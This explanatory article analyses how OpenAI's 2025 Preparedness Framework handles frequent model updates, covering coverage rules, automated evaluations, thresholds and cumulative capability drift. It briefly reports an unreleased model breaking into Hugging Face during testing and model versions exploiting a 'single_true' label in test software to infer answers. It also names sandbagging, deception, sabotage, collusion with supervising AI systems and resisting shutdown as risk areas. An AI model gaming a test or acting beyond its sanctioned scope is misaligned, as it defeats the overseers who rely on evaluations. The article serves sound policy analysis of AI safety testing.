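# How OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework handles frequent model updates

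## What is the Preparedness Framework, and why did frequent releases prompt its revision?

The Preparedness Framework is the policy that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses to test its AI models for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe and to decide what protections a model needs before release. The first edition, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), is dated 18 December 2023. OpenAI later wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had wanted a guide for spotting progress in dangerous capabilities and planning its response before any model had them. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the first edition with *Preparedness Framework* (2025), labelled "Version 2".

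OpenAI said it revised the framework partly because it had begun to improve and release models more often, sometimes without a large new training run. Frequent updates complicate any policy of this kind because thorough testing takes time and each result describes the model as it was when tested. If the model changes a few weeks later, someone has to decide whether the old result still holds.

Version 2 is due for replacement. On 18 August, OpenAI (2026) said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework and needed a broader approach that extended beyond it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported this as a rewrite and named two causes: an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, and a forthcoming model called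 Astra looked capable of more serious cyberattacks than earlier models. In early November 2026, the newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page included no successor. The company's legal compliance work has not displaced version 2 either. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets Californian and European rules, and called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

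### Severe harm and the two thresholds

Version 2 covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI deliberately chose this high threshold and leaves lesser harms to its other safety policies. An update that made a chatbot better at petty fraud could do real damage and still fall outside the framework.

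OpenAI measures a capability at every covered deployment (a new or updated release to which the framework's testing and review apply) only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe as defined above. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy. Three areas meet these criteria, and OpenAI calls them Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

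Five further areas are on a waiting list called Research Categories, for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long harmful plan without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is its ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources while resisting shutdown. Nuclear and radiological capabilities are on the list partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, which limits what OpenAI can study. The last two areas concern the tests and protections themselves. Sandbagging is a model's tendency to perform differently under evaluation than in real use, and undermining safeguards covers deception, sabotage and collusion with the AI systems that supervise it.

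Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High could significantly increase existing dangers, while one that reaches Critical could create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only a basic relevant technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the full production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
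| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
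| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by generational progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months |

A model would clearly reach High if, by explaining why each failed step went wrong, it enabled a person with some laboratory training to produce a known pathogen that they could not produce using textbooks and search engines. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and chained them together, so that just opening a file in the browser let it run commands on the underlying computer. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and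 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that it was the company's first model at Critical.

The High and Critical thresholds require safeguards at different stages. A model at High needs security controls during development, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. A model at Critical needs such safeguards during development as well, whether or not anyone plans to release it, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified what adequate Critical safeguards would be. In 2025 OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra seems to have reached Critical before that update. OpenAI judged it by a definition of Critical nearly the same as version 2's, though it uses "the model" where version 2 has "a tool-augmented model".

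### How a released model can change

A deployed AI system includes the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. It also includes software and tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and rules on who may use the system and how. OpenAI can change any of these without changing the product's name.

Under the framework, OpenAI judges risk by considering both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. Capabilities are what the model could do on its own or help a determined attacker do. OpenAI groups the safeguards against malicious users under three claims: that the model robustly refuses harmful requests, that monitoring catches misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale, and that the people with access are trustworthy. For a model that acts harmfully on its own, OpenAI adds safeguards such as oversight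 of the model's actions and limits on its tools, credentials and internet access. An update can increase a model's capabilities, weaken a safeguard, or do both.

A new base model clearly needs new tests, because OpenAI trains a new set of weights on a large amount of data and an earlier model's test results may not apply.

Further post-training is harder to judge. Post-training takes place after the base model exists, typically using worked examples or rewards for good answers, and it shapes both skill and behaviour. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques, though a comparison of two different models does not isolate the effect of one training change. If training can add that much resistance, a later round with a different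 aim could plausibly remove some of it. A round meant to make a model better at programming might also make it better at writing exploits.

Fine-tuning is the same sort of training on a narrower body of material. OpenAI can do it, and so can customers if OpenAI allows it, in which case they may choose examples that weaken the model's refusals. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model is usually weaker than the larger one, but it may be much stronger than the small model it replaces, and cheap enough to run in great numbers. Testing is needed to find out whether it is as cautious as the larger model. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing power. It is the least likely of these changes to add a dangerous skill, but it makes existing skills cheaper to use, and rounding every weight could change behaviour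 in borderline cases.

New tools can make a model more capable without any change to its weights. A model that can only describe an attack in text may be able to carry it out once it has a terminal and network access. OpenAI's plain-language account of GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating therefore covers what the model can do "with the right tools and access". OpenAI also treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding better software to wrap around a model. Products change in this way too. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card, the public document on the model's testing and safeguards, to cover "dots", a line of always-on agents that it had built on existing model and agent capabilities.

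Changes in access conditions can be the most drastic kind of change, and the most extreme example is releasing the weights. Once anyone can download a model, OpenAI can no longer monitor how people use it, ban accounts, or withdraw the model. Users can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. OpenAI therefore says its testing should match the access it expects to grant, for example by fine-tuning the model during evaluation if it intends to release the weights.

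To find out what an attacker might extract, OpenAI runs its capability evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, sometimes a separate variant made for the purpose. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but an update that damaged only the refusals could leave the capability scores unchanged, and OpenAI would have to check the safeguards separately to notice. Updates can also weaken monitoring. Part of OpenAI's newer monitoring consists of classifiers that, as OpenAI describes them, inspect a model's internal activity. New weights produce different internal activity, so such a detector would probably need at least a fresh check after an update.

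### Why faster releases called for new testing rules

For most of the history of large language models, making a much better model required a much larger training run. These runs were slow and expensive, and they gave safety testers a natural point to test. This is less true of reasoning models, beginning at OpenAI with o1, which are trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. Much of their improvement comes from further training of an existing base model. OpenAI says in version 2 of the framework that reasoning advances "can unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm", and that it could therefore develop and deploy better models more often than ever. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the text, adds that improvements sometimes came "without major new training runs".

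The Preparedness Framework's table of thresholds suggests the speed of progress OpenAI had in mind. It gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as the time such a step would take if progress were five times faster. An ordinary generation therefore took about twenty weeks in 2024, not counting the smaller updates in between.

The releases of autumn 2026 were even closer together. OpenAI lists an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, an addendum to the Astra system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Laboratory studies with human participants, or weeks of probing by outside experts, are hard to fit into gaps of ten to twenty days. OpenAI addressed this in version 2 by relying on automated tests that it can run on each release, and by periodically using slower expert work to check that those tests measure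 the right things.

Reasoning advances made frequent releases possible, but OpenAI chose its release schedule and could instead have kept the slower tests and shipped less often. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which gave some weight to doubts about relying on automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, whom The Decoder describes as OpenAI's chief of preparedness, said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Whether it did depends on how well the automated tests replace the slower ones, which OpenAI's stated reasons for the revision cannot establish.

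OpenAI gave three other reasons for the revision: stronger models would need safeguards that take more planning and coordination, a growing number of AI developers made it more important to share its current thinking, and the field had learned from experience how to do this work. The first reason became important for updates. In April 2025, OpenAI said that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. While that was true, checking an update mostly meant asking whether the model had become more dangerous. By June 2025, according to OpenAI, its models were approaching High capability in biology, and in February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Models at that level depend on safeguards for safety, so an update that weakens the safeguards can raise the risk even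 if the model is no more capable.

Under Version 2, OpenAI first determines whether the framework covers a release. It does if the release has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. For a covered release, staff run scalable evaluations, which are automated tests with warning scores fixed in advance, and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews that report and can ask for slower expert testing. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report must describe the protections and the evidence that they work, and the group judges whether the protections are sufficient. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.

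## Which model updates does the framework cover?

If version 2 of the framework does not cover an update, OpenAI does not have to take any of the steps that follow the coverage decision, from the scalable evaluations to review by the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Section 3.2 sets out the coverage rule in about half a page, with a general test, four examples, a footnote and a sentence on who settles doubtful cases.

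### The general test

The framework covers an update only if it has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks associated with that threshold.

The capability condition depends on a forecast that an update could plausibly reach High or Critical, not on proof that it has. OpenAI gives no probability for "plausible" and does not specify what evidence the forecast should use. (The 2023 version had a numerical trigger based on growth in training compute.) Two engineers could therefore agree that a programming update had a 2% chance of reaching High in cybersecurity and still disagree about whether the framework covered it.

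The safeguards condition should require a Safeguards Report that still addresses the risk after the update. The report lists the ways a deployment could cause severe harm, matches each to particular protections, and estimates the remaining risk. Suppose the report for a model rated High in biology relies on the model refusing dangerous laboratory questions, and an update makes it refuse less often. The report no longer addresses the risk, so the framework should cover the update even though the model has gained no new skill.

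One unaddressed threshold is enough to bring an update into scope. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, is an example. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company treated the model as High in biology and deployed it with the safeguards already in use for the GPT-5 family. It also treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Existing biology safeguards could not have kept such a model out of scope, because the cybersecurity risk was new. The same reasoning applies between levels. Astra needed stronger safeguards once OpenAI placed it at Critical, so a report written for High would not have been enough.

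### Four examples and a footnote

OpenAI illustrates the test with four kinds of covered deployment. One is every frontier model it plans to release externally, such as o1 and o3. OpenAI never defines "frontier model". This omission is significant because the label alone seems to bring a model into scope, without any estimate of how much the model has improved.

The framework also covers any agentic system, meaning AI that carries out tasks by taking actions, if it represents a substantial increase in the "capability frontier". This includes significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use, so an upgrade to an internal coding agent could require testing. OpenAI does not say whether the frontier means its own best system or the best system anywhere.

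The framework also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply.

The framework covers incremental updates and distilled models only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Routine updates are therefore outside the framework by default, which matters most for a company that updates its models often. Read literally, "unexpectedly" excludes an update that OpenAI expected to be much more capable. OpenAI presumably did not intend that, and the general test would still cover such an update if it might reach a new threshold.

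The framework can also cover a model before release. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk while still in development, the company will choose a checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) and apply the framework to it.

Footnote 6 strengthens the default for small updates. OpenAI writes that a model it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from one already found to be below High will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. "Safety measures" could mean tests or protections, but the term probably includes tests because the footnote belongs to a list of deployments that need testing.

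The presumption is reasonable for quantisation and fairly reasonable for distillation, since neither is likely to produce a model more capable than its parent. It is doubtful for fine-tuning, which may be intended to teach the model something its parent could not do.

OpenAI applied similar reasoning in October 2025 when it released two models that sort content by a policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as fine-tuned versions of its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. Because the fine-tuning used no additional biological or cybersecurity data, OpenAI decided that its earlier worst-case testing of the gpt-oss models still applied.

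That earlier work was unusually thorough. The *gpt-oss model card* reports that OpenAI ran the scalable evaluations on the larger parent, gpt-oss-120b, and found it below the indicative thresholds in all three Tracked Categories. OpenAI then fine-tuned it as an attacker might, to make it as dangerous as it could in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. The SAG reviewed the results and concluded that the model still did not reach High. Further training to label content was therefore unlikely to produce a model more dangerous than that one. An update meant to improve general reasoning is a harder case, because it might make a model better at planning an experiment even if the training data contained no biology.

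Footnote 6 has also become less useful to OpenAI as its models have improved. The presumption applies only when the parent model is below High, and by early 2026 OpenAI was treating leading models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. The presumption might still apply to self-improvement, where GPT-5.3-Codex remained below High, if OpenAI applies the footnote to each category separately, but OpenAI does not say whether it does.

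### Noticing a gain before measuring it

Version 2 requires OpenAI to run scalable evaluations on every covered model before deployment. As OpenAI's example is worded, an incremental update is covered when it significantly increases capability. But scalable evaluations are OpenAI's main routine way to find such increases in the dangerous areas. Taken literally, the rule requires OpenAI to notice an increase before it has to run the evaluations that would measure it.

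The rule is only partly circular, because OpenAI has other evidence. Staff know what data they used in training, they run ordinary benchmarks, and they can try the model before release. A big jump on a programming test would be good reason to suspect a gain in cybersecurity. The capability condition also requires only a plausible chance, so a well-founded suspicion should be enough. This evidence is weakest for narrow skills that ordinary benchmarks do not measure, such as explaining why a particular laboratory procedure failed. A real gain there might go unnoticed amid a general improvement in helpfulness.

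OpenAI could avoid the problem by running the scalable evaluations on every update, whether or not the framework required it. It may already do this, but version 2 contains no commitment to do so.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly fills this gap in version 2. It describes "light touch" evaluations that OpenAI may run at certain trigger points, including the release of an updated model. The results would help OpenAI decide whether it needs more protections or a revised Model Report, the document that records its risk assessment. However, OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run these evaluations, so an updated model could still be released without one.

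That document also differs in scope. Its definition of harm is much broader, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It covers models that meet the definitions in Californian and EU law, which depend in part on the amount of computation used in training, so OpenAI can decide whether a model is in scope without first estimating how dangerous it is. Updates to a model already in scope do require such an estimate, because OpenAI revises the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds.

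### Updates to a model already at High

The safeguards condition creates a different problem once OpenAI has a Safeguards Report for a High capability. Suppose the next model is also at High in biology, the same protections still work, and it has no plausible chance of reaching any other threshold. Section 3.2 can be read in two ways in this case.

On the narrow reading, the new model is out of scope because it fails the general test. OpenAI introduces its list as examples of deployments that meet the test, so a model that fails the test cannot qualify by appearing on the list. The entry on changed deployment conditions fits this reading, since it covers a change only when the existing reports no longer apply. There is also a practical argument for this reading. If OpenAI already assumes that a model is at High and has the protections for that level, another evaluation confirming High may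 not change what OpenAI does.

On the broad reading, "every frontier model" has no exceptions, so OpenAI must test the new model whatever reports already exist. Two other passages in version 2 support this. When the SAG finds that a covered model has crossed a threshold, it recommends safeguards "if they have not already been implemented and assessed". OpenAI also expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, because many can carry over from earlier deployments. Both passages make most sense if models with existing protections still go through the process. On the narrow reading, such models could still be in scope because of some other threshold, but that explanation seems strained.

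The broad reading is probably better, and certainly safer. The High level covers a wide range of ability, so protections that worked for a model just above the threshold might fail for one much further above it. For example, monitoring might take a day to catch a misuser who now needs only an hour. Without fresh tests, OpenAI would also have a weaker basis for saying the model had no plausible chance of reaching Critical.

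OpenAI's publications about its updates do not make clear which reading it uses. In its safety document for GPT-5.1, OpenAI referred readers to the original GPT-5 system card for its assessment of frontier capabilities and said that it was "continuing to treat" the new model as High in biology and chemistry. This would be allowed under the narrow reading without any new tests, and under the broad reading if OpenAI had tested the model and then reused the earlier protections.

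The disagreement now matters less for OpenAI's most capable models than it did. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, so it would be hard to argue that a comparable new model had no plausible chance of doing the same, and a Safeguards Report for High would not address that risk. The disagreement still matters for models that are at High but well short of Critical. The framework does not automatically require a new test for an incremental update that OpenAI does not call a frontier model, even under the broad reading.

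### How small updates can add up

When OpenAI judges each update separately, a model can pass an indicative threshold without being tested again. Suppose the threshold on a scalable evaluation is 60%, and a model scores 40% when OpenAI tests it in full. OpenAI then releases five updates, each of which would score five points higher than the one before. None of them looks like a significant gain, so OpenAI does not rerun the evaluation, even though the fifth update would score 65%.

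| Model | Score it would get | Gain over predecessor | Gain over last fully tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, fully tested | 40% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 45% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Update 2 | 50% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Update 3 | 55% | 5 points | 15 points |
| Update 4 | 60% | 5 points | 20 points |
| Update 5 | 65% | 5 points | 25 points |

By the end, the model in public use is five points above the score that should have triggered a closer look.

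The result depends on which earlier model OpenAI compares each update with, and version 2 does not specify one. Suppose OpenAI considers a 10-point gain significant. If it compares each update with the model immediately before it, it will never find a gain that large. If it compares each update with the last fully tested model, it will test update 2, record 50%, and use that score as the new baseline. It will then test update 4 and find that the model has reached the indicative threshold.

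More generally, let *g* be the smallest gain that OpenAI would call significant. If OpenAI compares each update with the last tested model, every untested model must be less than *g* points above a measured score. If it compares each update with its predecessor instead, *n* updates can add up to almost *n* × *g* points without any one of them counting as significant.

Even the better comparison can fail if *g* is too large. A model last measured at 55% could rise to 64%, past the 60% threshold, without reaching the 10-point trigger. Ruling this out requires a *g* no larger than the gap between the last measured score and the threshold, which here is five points.

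In the example, OpenAI could miss that the capability condition applies, because nobody there knows that the model is at 55%. An update from 55% has a plausible chance of reaching 60%, but the last measured score is 40%, and another small update from there looks harmless. Running the evaluation once or twice between updates might not reveal the increase either. If the evaluation had 100 questions, chance alone would typically move a score by about five points, so one step would be hard to distinguish from chance, though the full 25-point gain would stand out.

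In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, suggests adding a safety buffer to test results. Tests give only a lower bound on capability, and the buffer would allow for what better testing methods might draw out of the model. He notes that OpenAI mentions no buffer. A buffer would also help with updates. If OpenAI allowed 15 points for untested improvements, it would have to test again before the total gain since the last full test exceeded 15 points.

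Footnote 6 gives some support for comparing an update with the last tested model. The presumption applies to models made from one that OpenAI has already found to be below High. Update 1 qualifies because OpenAI tested its parent, but update 2 is made from update 1, which was not tested. Either the presumption does not cover update 2, or it covers it because the starting model was tested, in which case the starting model would be the natural baseline for judging the gain. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is clearer. One ground it gives for leaving a Model Report unchanged is that capabilities have not materially changed "since the last update", which most naturally means the last update to the report. On that reading, small gains would add up across model updates until they amounted to a material change.

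OpenAI's system cards tend to compare a model with its predecessor. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses GPT-5.3 Instant for a similar reason. These baselines help readers interpret the published results, but OpenAI does not present them as how it decides which updates to test.

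The Instant models show that a series of ordinary updates can reach a new level. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) described a model that answered faster and used fewer unnecessary caveats, with safety measures "largely the same" as its predecessor's. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant two months later, and it was the first Instant model that the company treated as High in both its cybersecurity category and its biological and chemical category. OpenAI recognised the change, so this is not an example of undetected drift.

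Drift might not go unnoticed for long, because new models arrive every few weeks and OpenAI repeats the scalable evaluations for any release it treats as a frontier model. It compares the scores with a fixed threshold, regardless of how earlier models scored. If update 5 were such a release, its 65% would be above the 60% threshold and the SAG would see the result. For example, at the first launch under version 2, the SAG reviewed the evaluations of o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and OpenAI reported that neither reached High in any category.

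This reply depends on OpenAI applying the frontier label often enough and to the right models. OpenAI decides when to use the label, and in April 2025 it said GPT-4.1 did not qualify. A line of small, cheap models could go through many updates without receiving it. Retesting OpenAI's flagship model would not show how much those smaller models had improved.

### Who settles doubtful cases

When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides. This is sensible for cases that reach the group, but OpenAI does not say who first sorts updates or who must refer a doubtful one. If a product team thinks an update is plainly minor, nobody may regard the case as unclear, and the SAG may never hear of it. The group has a general duty to oversee how OpenAI carries out the framework, so it could ask for a list of every update that staff judged out of scope, but Version 2 does not require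 one.

The record-keeping commitments have the same gap. OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the SAG and the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations. OpenAI need not keep any such record for an update that never reaches the group. It commits to publishing results only for "major deployments", another term it does not define. It does not have to publish which updates it judged out of scope or why.

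Publishing a reason need not take much work. OpenAI explained its decision about the gpt-oss-safeguard models in two sentences, which were enough for an outsider to understand the argument and disagree with it. Stein-Perlman welcomed the framework's wide scope, including its coverage of agents used only inside OpenAI, but thought the company's disclosures about its evaluations were inadequate and did not expect them to change much. He also pointed out that outside evaluation happens only when OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it. If OpenAI releases a new version of a model without a system card, outsiders cannot tell whether the company tested it and found nothing of concern, judged it out of scope, or never considered the question.

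## How do automated evaluations test each new release?

Each scalable evaluation measures a skill that a model would need to reach High or Critical capability. If the model scores above the indicative threshold, a warning score set in advance, experts can examine the model more closely in what OpenAI calls a deep dive.

### From a threat to a threshold score

To build a test, OpenAI first needs a theory of what stops people from causing severe harm today. In biology, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one of the main obstacles is laboratory skill. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by doing the work, and much of the rest is troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed.

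A test called TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions that require this skill. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves. For each procedure, they wrote three questions that each introduced a realistic mistake, described the failed result, and asked what had gone wrong. The procedures are not available online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

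OpenAI then compares the model's score with an indicative threshold. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set the threshold at their 80th percentile, which was 36.4%. With so few people, that figure depends heavily on one or two of them. Still, choosing it beforehand prevents staff who want to release a model from raising it after seeing the result.

TroubleshootingBench is only a proxy for the High threshold in biology. The threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help, but the test compares the model with experts and involves no novices. Presumably, a model that troubleshoots better than most experts could give a novice the expert advice they lack. That is plausible, but a novice might still misunderstand good advice or lack the manual skill to follow it.

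### Getting the model's best performance

A model can score badly because it lacks a skill or because the testers failed to bring the skill out. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. In version 2, OpenAI says it will do this mainly by using the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available at the time. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it try again.

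A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* of April 2025 reports hacking scores based on 12 attempts at each challenge. A model with a 20% chance of solving a challenge on one attempt has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹²). The higher figure is more relevant because an attacker who can check whether an exploit worked can keep trying.

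The rule on refusals matters just as much. One test for o3 and o4-mini asked for long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat. The versions OpenAI planned to release consistently refused the operational planning questions. OpenAI had also trained "helpful-only" versions, which answer such requests, and these seemed able to put together relevant information on all five stages. Testing only the release versions would have measured their tendency to refuse and revealed little about their knowledge.

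As a shortcut, OpenAI ran Astra's four tests of High capability in biology on a version that sometimes refused to answer. It also calculated a score that counted every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some questions with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
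| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Counting refusals as correct moved Astra from well below the threshold to above it on the tacit knowledge test. The test has 60 questions, so Astra's scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores. On OpenAI's test, that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. Counting refusals as correct is the more cautious choice, but it makes updates harder to compare, because an update that refuses more often can get a higher adjusted score without any gain in knowledge. For this reason, OpenAI attributed most of Astra's very large jumps on some tests to its safety training.

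Even a carefully elicited score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI says it includes this uncertainty in its assessments, but version 2 of the framework does not explain how.

### Deep dives and the final judgement

A deep dive can include attacks by human experts, consultations, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations. Version 2 calls for periodic deep dives but does not specify how often, and the SAG can also request one.

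OpenAI's own security experts ran one such investigation on Astra, using widely deployed software that included a browser and the core of an operating system. They gave the model a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 sub-agents (copies that work on parts of a task). The experts could supervise for safety and check results, but not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. An automated grader might well have recorded this as a full success, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

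Outside testers got a less clear result. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI does not explain why its own experts saw more. The reason might be that the targets, or the time and computing power available, were different.

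OpenAI nevertheless placed Astra at Critical. One of the two ways to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI describes only two targets, so its conclusion required some extrapolation, which version 2 allows. No test score automatically determines the level. OpenAI makes a holistic judgement from all the available evidence, including how reliable each test is. It also had to judge the biology results, where Astra was above the threshold on three tests and below it on the fourth, and it treated Astra as High.

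This flexibility is useful when tests are flawed or disagree, but it also means OpenAI could set aside an alarming score. A fixed threshold makes that harder to do unnoticed, as long as OpenAI publishes both the score and its reasons.

### Tests that became too easy

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Several of OpenAI's tests saturated within about a year and a half.

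In April 2025, OpenAI tested o3's hacking ability with more than 100 "capture the flag" challenges, which require breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. With 12 attempts at each, o3 solved 89% of the challenges at high-school level, 68% at college level and 59% at professional level. In a harder test, called Cyber Range, the model had to attack an imitation company network by finding an unprotected server, stealing a password, taking over the company's web server and extracting data from cloud storage. Neither o3 nor o4-mini could complete it unaided or with hints, though both often succeeded when OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code. OpenAI used these results to explain why it did not rate either model High in cybersecurity.

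By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench because models had saturated both. The replacements are much harder. ExploitBench, for example, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model earns credit for up to 16 steps towards running its own code on the target machine.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected that Astra's knowledge of old flaws from training had inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. So OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Memory therefore cannot explain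 all of its performance. The original benchmark could not have measured any further improvement, because Astra had already scored 100%.

Biology and AI research followed a similar pattern. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench. For the Critical threshold in biology, it replaced two of its three earlier tests with three new ones based on unpublished laboratory data. One of the retired tests asked the model which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without saying how many would. Some unfinished versions of the model worked out that there was only one because a label in the test software contained "single_true". In AI research, o3 and o4-mini had near-perfect scores on coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews. The newer tests include 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days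 to fix. Astra solved 78%, which was below the indicative threshold for High.

When OpenAI replaces a test, new scores can't be compared directly with older ones. OpenAI can recover some of the comparison by running the previous model on the new test, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The new thresholds are also less certain. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three new biology tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It called these thresholds preliminary and said it expected to change them.

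A saturated test may still be useful for smaller models. Capture-the-flag challenges reveal little about Astra, but they could help show whether a smaller model had moved closer to the High capability threshold after an update. OpenAI would be wise to keep the old tests for models that still fail them.

OpenAI could instead count what a model achieves on real software, where there is no maximum score. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated high severity. Such results are more convincing than a benchmark score but harder to turn into a threshold, because the count depends on how long people search and how many flaws remain.

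### Where to set the alarm

OpenAI says it wants tests with high recall, the share of real threshold crossings that a test catches, and high precision, the share of its alarms that are real. Improving one usually worsens the other. If OpenAI lowers an indicative threshold, it will miss fewer dangerous models but order more deep dives on harmless ones.

Suppose OpenAI screens 20 updates in a year, two of which cross a capability threshold, and every alarm leads to a deep dive. One set of tests catches 90% of crossings and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other updates. Another set catches 98% of crossings but raises a false alarm on 30% of the other updates.

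| | 90% recall, 10% false alarms | 98% recall, 30% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Needless deep dives per year | 18 × 0.10 = 1.8 | 18 × 0.30 = 5.4 |
| Share of deep dives that are needless | 50% | 73% |
| Chance of missing at least one crossing | 1 − 0.90² = 19% | 1 − 0.98² = 4% |

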